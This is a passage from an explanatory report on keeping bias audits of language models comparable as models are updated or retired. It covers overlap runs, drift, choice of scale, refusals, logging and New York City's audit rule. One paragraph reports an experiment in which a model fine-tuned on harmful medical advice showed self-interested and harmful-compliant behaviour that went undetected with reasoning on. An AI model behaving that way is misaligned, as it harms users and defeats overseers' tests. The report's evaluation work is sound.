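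*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found a similar split between hiring and pay in older models from 2023 and 2024. Overall, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. All except GPT-4 and Gemini still offered women lower salaries on average, but the overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate requests, so the models were not lowering salaries to offset job offers.

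Post-training may have covered decisions about whom to select more thoroughly than questions about pay, but none of these studies tested that. Missing information could also contribute, because salary prompts often say little about the candidate. In the hiring experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler, the advantage for women was about 29 percent smaller when the résumé listed no work experience, which is not enough to turn an advantage into a penalty.

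The salary audits also used different prompts and cues, so they can't show whether the pay gap has grown or shrunk over time. An auditor could find out by giving older and newer models the same candidates and asking whether to interview each person and what salary that person should request.

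## Keeping results comparable when models change or are withdrawn

Suppose a 2024 audit found a gap of 4 percentage points between two groups in a model's legal advice, and a 2026 audit found no gap in the model that replaced it. The new model may treat the two groups more evenly, or the new test may be worse at finding gaps. Suppose the second team also ran the new test on the old model to help distinguish between these explanations.

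| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4 points | not run |
| New test | 1 point | 0 points |

The old model's gap is 4 points on the old test and 1 point on the new one. Switching to the new model removes the last point. So the change of test accounts for 3 points of the apparent 4-point drop, perhaps because the new test's scenarios stated more facts.

The second team did an overlap run, testing the old and new models in the same way at the same time. Anything else that has changed since 2024, such as the auditor's software, then affects both models. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives similar advice to companies that build on language models. It rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change alone first.

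Running the old test on the new model would fill the empty cell and check the split. If the result were 3 points, the change of model would account for 1 point under either test. If it were 0, the change of model would account for 4 points on the old test and 1 on the new one, probably because the new test leaves little room for a gap to appear with any model. In that case, no single split would be correct, and the auditor should publish all four results.

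A change between two gaps is also harder to measure than either gap. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the change is

√(SE_old² + SE_new²).

With 1,000 matched pairs per model, as in the earlier worked example, the smallest detectable gap is about 2.7 points and the smallest detectable change in a gap is about 3.8 points. The one point due to the model here would be far too small to detect.

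### When the old model is gone

An overlap run is impossible once the provider has withdrawn the old model. If the auditor kept the exact prompts, settings and scoring key, the next best step is to run the old test on the new model and compare the result with the archived one. If the auditor also kept the full replies, they can change the scoring key and rescore the old replies with the new one.

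A third model can also link the two tests if it was tested on the old one and is still available. Suppose its gap is 5 points on the old test and 2 points on the new one. Changing the test then lowers the gap by about 3 points, so the new model's gap of 0 would correspond to about 3 points on the old test, compared with the old model's 4. This assumes that the change affects all models equally, which the auditor can check by using several linking models. Open-weight models work well for this because the auditor can keep a copy. If the auditor has neither the old prompts nor a linking model, the difference between the two audits is not evidence of a trend.

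### The same audit over 13 months

The most detailed study of how audit results change over time tested models' decisions rather than their advice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had models from five providers act as venture capitalists, decide whether to fund a startup, and name an amount in euros. The study made 248,400 calls to the models in total, on September 14, 2025, September 14, 2026, and October 18 and 19, 2026.

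The main pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run tested 216 versions of the founder 25 times each, for 5,400 calls.

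The largest effect overall was an advantage for founders from elite universities, who are not a protected group. Facchini chose this effect because it was large enough to track, and does not claim it is unfair. The study is therefore better evidence about how long an audit's figures stay accurate than about discrimination.

Only one of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier a year later. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service used in the audit. All three became unavailable within nine months of the first run. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4.1's shutdown for January 14, 2027.

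The table shows how much time an auditor might have for an overlap run.

| Company | Notice promised in its documentation | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models tested |

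OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Facchini also examined the companies' terms of service and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model.

### One identifier a year later

GPT-4.1 received identical prompts in 2025 and 2026, under an identifier that included the model's date. The next table gives some of the standardised effects (d) on the amount invested, where d is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A positive number favours the group named first.

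| GPT-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite or other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female or male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British or US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The 5,400 calls used only 36 names. When Facchini allowed for the repeated names, no single effect changed significantly between the two years. The corrected p-value for the fall in the elite effect was 0.585, compared with 0.029 when every call counted as an independent observation. The difference between the years was still significant in a joint test of nine effects (p = 0.005), so the overall pattern probably changed, but the data don't show which effects changed.

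The cause is also uncertain. Facchini distinguishes version drift, where a provider changes how it runs the same model, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Such a change could explain the result, but there is no evidence that one happened here.

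The October run is a rough check on ordinary variation. GPT-4.1's elite effect changed about ten times as much over the year as over the following five weeks, while its gender effect changed no more over the year than over those weeks. Other models were less stable over those five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap in euros nearly doubled, from about €36,700 to €71,100. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite effect fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. One repeat per model isn't enough to establish how much change is normal, so some of GPT-4.1's change over the year may also be ordinary variation.

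### Successors with effects of a different size and form

Each of the four models from 2025 has a successor that a customer might adopt in its place. The next table compares them.

| Models | Elite effect (d) | Elite gap | Female effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 to 0.34 | €12,966 to €24,987 | 0.22 to 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.7 Flash | 0.42 to 0.41 | €32,141 to €21,051 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
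| DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 Pro | 0.24 to 0.77 | €31,421 to €75,055 | 0.19 to 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2411 to 2512 | 0.23 to 0.51 | €24,084 to €19,691 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

In joint tests, every successor differed from its predecessor. Only the OpenAI comparison is an overlap run, with both models tested on the same day. The others compare a model from 2025 with one from 2026, so part of the difference could come from changes in how the companies ran the models. After correction for all 36 comparisons, only DeepSeek's increases in the elite and female effects remained significant.

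DeepSeek's elite effect also took a different form. The 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave them €30,435 more. The 2026 model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. (The amounts are a loose comparison, because the founders who got funding differ between the two groups.)

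Women received more than men on average in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch, with effects from 0.07 to 0.54, and the advantage grew in three of the four successor pairs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on universities, because the elite effect was measured with the same names at both kinds of university, while the gender effect compares 18 women's names with 18 men's names. ChatGPT generated the names, and Facchini did not check how people perceive them. Results by origin are weaker still, since each origin had three names per gender. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out one name could reverse the direction of an origin effect, but only if the effect was small.

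Facchini concludes that the bias is a property of the whole class of models, while the evidence applies to one model on one date, and recommends auditing successive models from a provider rather than just one. Testing several models is sensible, but the direction of the bias may be less stable for other groups. The elite advantage appeared in every run, whereas the racial gap in hiring reversed between GPT-3.5-turbo and several later models tested by Gao and colleagues. The theory also came after the data from the first two dates, so those data can't test it independently.

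### Earlier comparisons of ChatGPT versions

An early overlap run on advice shows how much else can change between model versions. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent the same 98,800 prompts on June 29 and 30, 2024, to each of four ChatGPT models released between June 2023 and May 2024. In half of the prompts, a recent graduate about to join Google asked what salary to request, and in the rest a hiring manager asked what to offer.

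The graduate's recommended salary rose with every version. Geiger and colleagues report a total rise of almost 40 percent and a median increase of $25,000, but their table of differences between models shows an increase of $35,500, or about 35 percent. Wages for comparable workers rose by about 2 percent over the period.

The gender gap in dollars hardly changed between versions. The oldest recommended $847 more to graduates with he/him pronouns than to those with she/her, and the newest recommended $809 more. The amount recommended differed between versions by about 40 times the gender gap. If a provider replaced a model halfway through an audit, and the auditor had asked about all the men first, the measured gender gap would mostly reflect the change of model. Auditors can prevent this by alternating between groups throughout the run.

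Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a set of opinion questions, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. To find out how much of this was random, they ran each version twice. Between runs, 2.8 percent of the March version's answers and 7.0 percent of the June version's answers changed, so most of the 27 percent was a real difference between the versions.

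Sampling the same model twice in this way is called a null test, because the true difference is zero. Auditors should run one on the disparity between groups as well as on individual answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* makes a null test the first step in looking for changes in a model's behaviour.

### Why the scale matters

Even in a perfect overlap run, where the old and new models answer the same prompts, a disparity can shrink on one scale and grow on another. Suppose the old model gives favourable answers to 54 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, and the new model gives them to 97 and 96 percent. The gap falls from 4 percentage points to 1, but the odds ratio rises from about 1.17 to 1.35.

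| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, A minus B | 4 points | 1 point |
| Favourable rate, B divided by A | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Unfavourable rate, B divided by A | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| Odds ratio, A to B | 1.17 | 1.35 |

The new model's odds of a favourable answer are 97/3 for group A and 96/4 for group B, so the odds ratio is 1.35. If the ratio had stayed at 1.17, the new model's gap would have been only about 0.6 percentage points.

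For every 1,000 people in each group, the old model gives group B 40 fewer favourable answers than group A, and the new model gives 10 fewer. The difference in percentage points reflects this fall in harm, so it is the better measure for estimating how many users a disparity affects. The odds ratio is better for studying how strongly a model responds to the identity cue, because a general rise in favourable answers affects it less.

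The odds ratio is also unstable when nearly every answer is favourable. With 1,000 independent answers per group, the 95 percent interval around 1.35 runs from about 0.83 to 2.18, so the apparent increase from 1.17 could easily be chance. An auditor should choose the main measure before seeing the results and publish the favourable rate for each group, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

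Standardised effects can mislead in a similar way. In the Mistral pair, the elite gap fell from €24,084 in the older model to €19,691 in the newer one, a change that was not statistically significant. The standard deviation of the amounts given to founders fell much further, from about €106,000 to €39,000, so the gap divided by the standard deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.51.

The OpenAI pair showed the opposite pattern. The gap in euros nearly doubled while the standardised effect fell slightly. For Google, the gap fell by a third and the standardised effect barely changed. Both measures clearly moved in the same direction only for DeepSeek. The gap in euros matters more to a founder, unless an investor ranks the amounts and funds only the highest. Similarly, the gender gap that Geiger and colleagues found stayed nearly constant in dollars but fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 percent of the typical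 recommended salary, because the salaries had risen.

### Changed defaults and formats

A new model may also have different default settings. The most important is whether the model reasons before it answers, which a newer model may do where an older one did not. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan trained a small open model on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice, then tested it for self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The same model can therefore pass or fail the same test depending on this setting, though the experiment did not measure demographic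 disparities.

An auditor cannot always match the old model's settings on the new one. Facchini switched reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro but could not for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature setting. An auditor can run the new model twice, once with settings as close as possible to the old model's and once with its defaults. The first run better isolates the effect of changing models, and the second is closer to what most users get.

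Refusals can make two results incomparable even when the prompts are identical. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of a set of opinion questions in March 2023 and 22.1 percent in June. A disparity calculated from the June answers would cover only the questions the model still answered. The auditor should report refusal rates and compare the versions on questions that both answered. In the salary audit, the oldest model refused 2.8 percent of the graduates' requests, while the later ones refused almost none.

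A change in format can look like a change in quality. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version added formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52 percent of the March answers and 70 percent of the June answers passed the tests.

A program that reads advice could fail in the same way, and more often for one group than another. In the October 2026 investment runs, Facchini found that 0.73 percent of Claude's replies about founders with minority names did not fit the expected format, compared with 0.27 percent for founders with majority names. A fixed rule recovered all of these replies. Dropping them would have barely changed the main results, but the missing replies would not have been a random sample.

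### Published test questions

Once an auditor publishes a set of questions, later models may learn from them. Chen and colleagues built a new programming test from recent problems because models could have seen older problems in their training data. The same risk applies to advice audits, since several teams have reused the questions from Oxford.

An auditor can keep some questions private to check whether a new model's gap is smaller because it has seen the public ones. Suppose the old model has a gap of 4 points on both sets, and the new model has a gap of 1 point on the public questions and 3 points on the private ones. The gap fell by 3 points on the public questions but by only 1 point on the private ones, which the new model could not have learned from, so up to 2 points of the public improvement may come from having seen the questions. The two sets need to be equally difficult, so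 the auditor can write all the questions together and divide them at random. Private questions lose some protection once the auditor sends them to a provider, which may keep them.

### What to freeze, log and repeat

The auditor should freeze the exact prompts the models received, not just a template, along with the list of names, the settings, the scoring key and the analysis code. The files for the investment audit contained a second version of the prompt that limited the amounts, and only the saved prompts could show which version the models had received in 2025. Facchini then confirmed that the 2025 and 2026 prompt files were identical.

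The log should record the full text of every reply, along with the time, the settings, the model identifier requested and the model name returned. In 2025, the software for the investment audit did not save the returned name. Billing records later supported the identification of three of the four models, but OpenAI's records did not go back far enough to cover GPT-4.1, the one model that could be tested again.

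Getting the same model name back doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since Claude's results shifted in five weeks under the same name. Companies that build on these models have the same problem. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

Auditors can run cheaper checks between full audits. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of single tokens. It identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so a hosted copy of an open model isn't necessarily stable either.

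Many providers do not reveal token probabilities. For these cases, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so a slight change in the model can visibly shift how often each one appears. Such prompts have to be found separately for each endpoint, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all of them. These methods can detect that something has changed, but not whether the disparity between groups has changed, so a detected change is a reason to rerun the matched pairs.

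At the start, the auditor should run the full test twice on the same model, and again a few weeks later, to learn how much the disparity varies without any known change. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a shutdown, redirects a name to another model, or changes a model's technical fingerprint. If the provider announces a shutdown, the auditor should do the overlap run during the notice period.

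### New York City's one-year rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) instead sets a time limit, prohibiting employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an audit has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and still required the annual audit in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

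The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. This is the second measure in the table of scales above, where it rose from 0.93 to 0.99 while the odds ratio moved further from equality. The rule requires the employer to publish the audit's date and results, but not the version of the model.

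The rule sets no separate deadline for a new audit when the model behind a tool changes. If the four models in the investment study had been part of hiring tools audited in September 2025, the audits would have been less than nine months old when three of the models became unavailable. An employer that switched to a successor model might argue that it was still using the same tool, and the rule's definitions do not settle the question.

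An audit can include data from a model that the tool no longer uses. The rule normally requires records from real use of the tool, and one of its examples allows an employer to rely on three years of them. Suppose a tool selected 50 percent of men and 50 percent of women for two years, then switched to a model that selected 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women in the third. If the numbers of men and women applying stayed the same each year, the impact ratio over the three years is 0.93, although the current model's ratio is 0.80. Reporting results separately for each model would show the drop.

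A poor audit result does not by itself require the employer to stop using the tool. NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law covers tools that assess applicants and employees for hiring or promotion, so it does not require an audit of a chatbot that advises an applicant on what salary to request.
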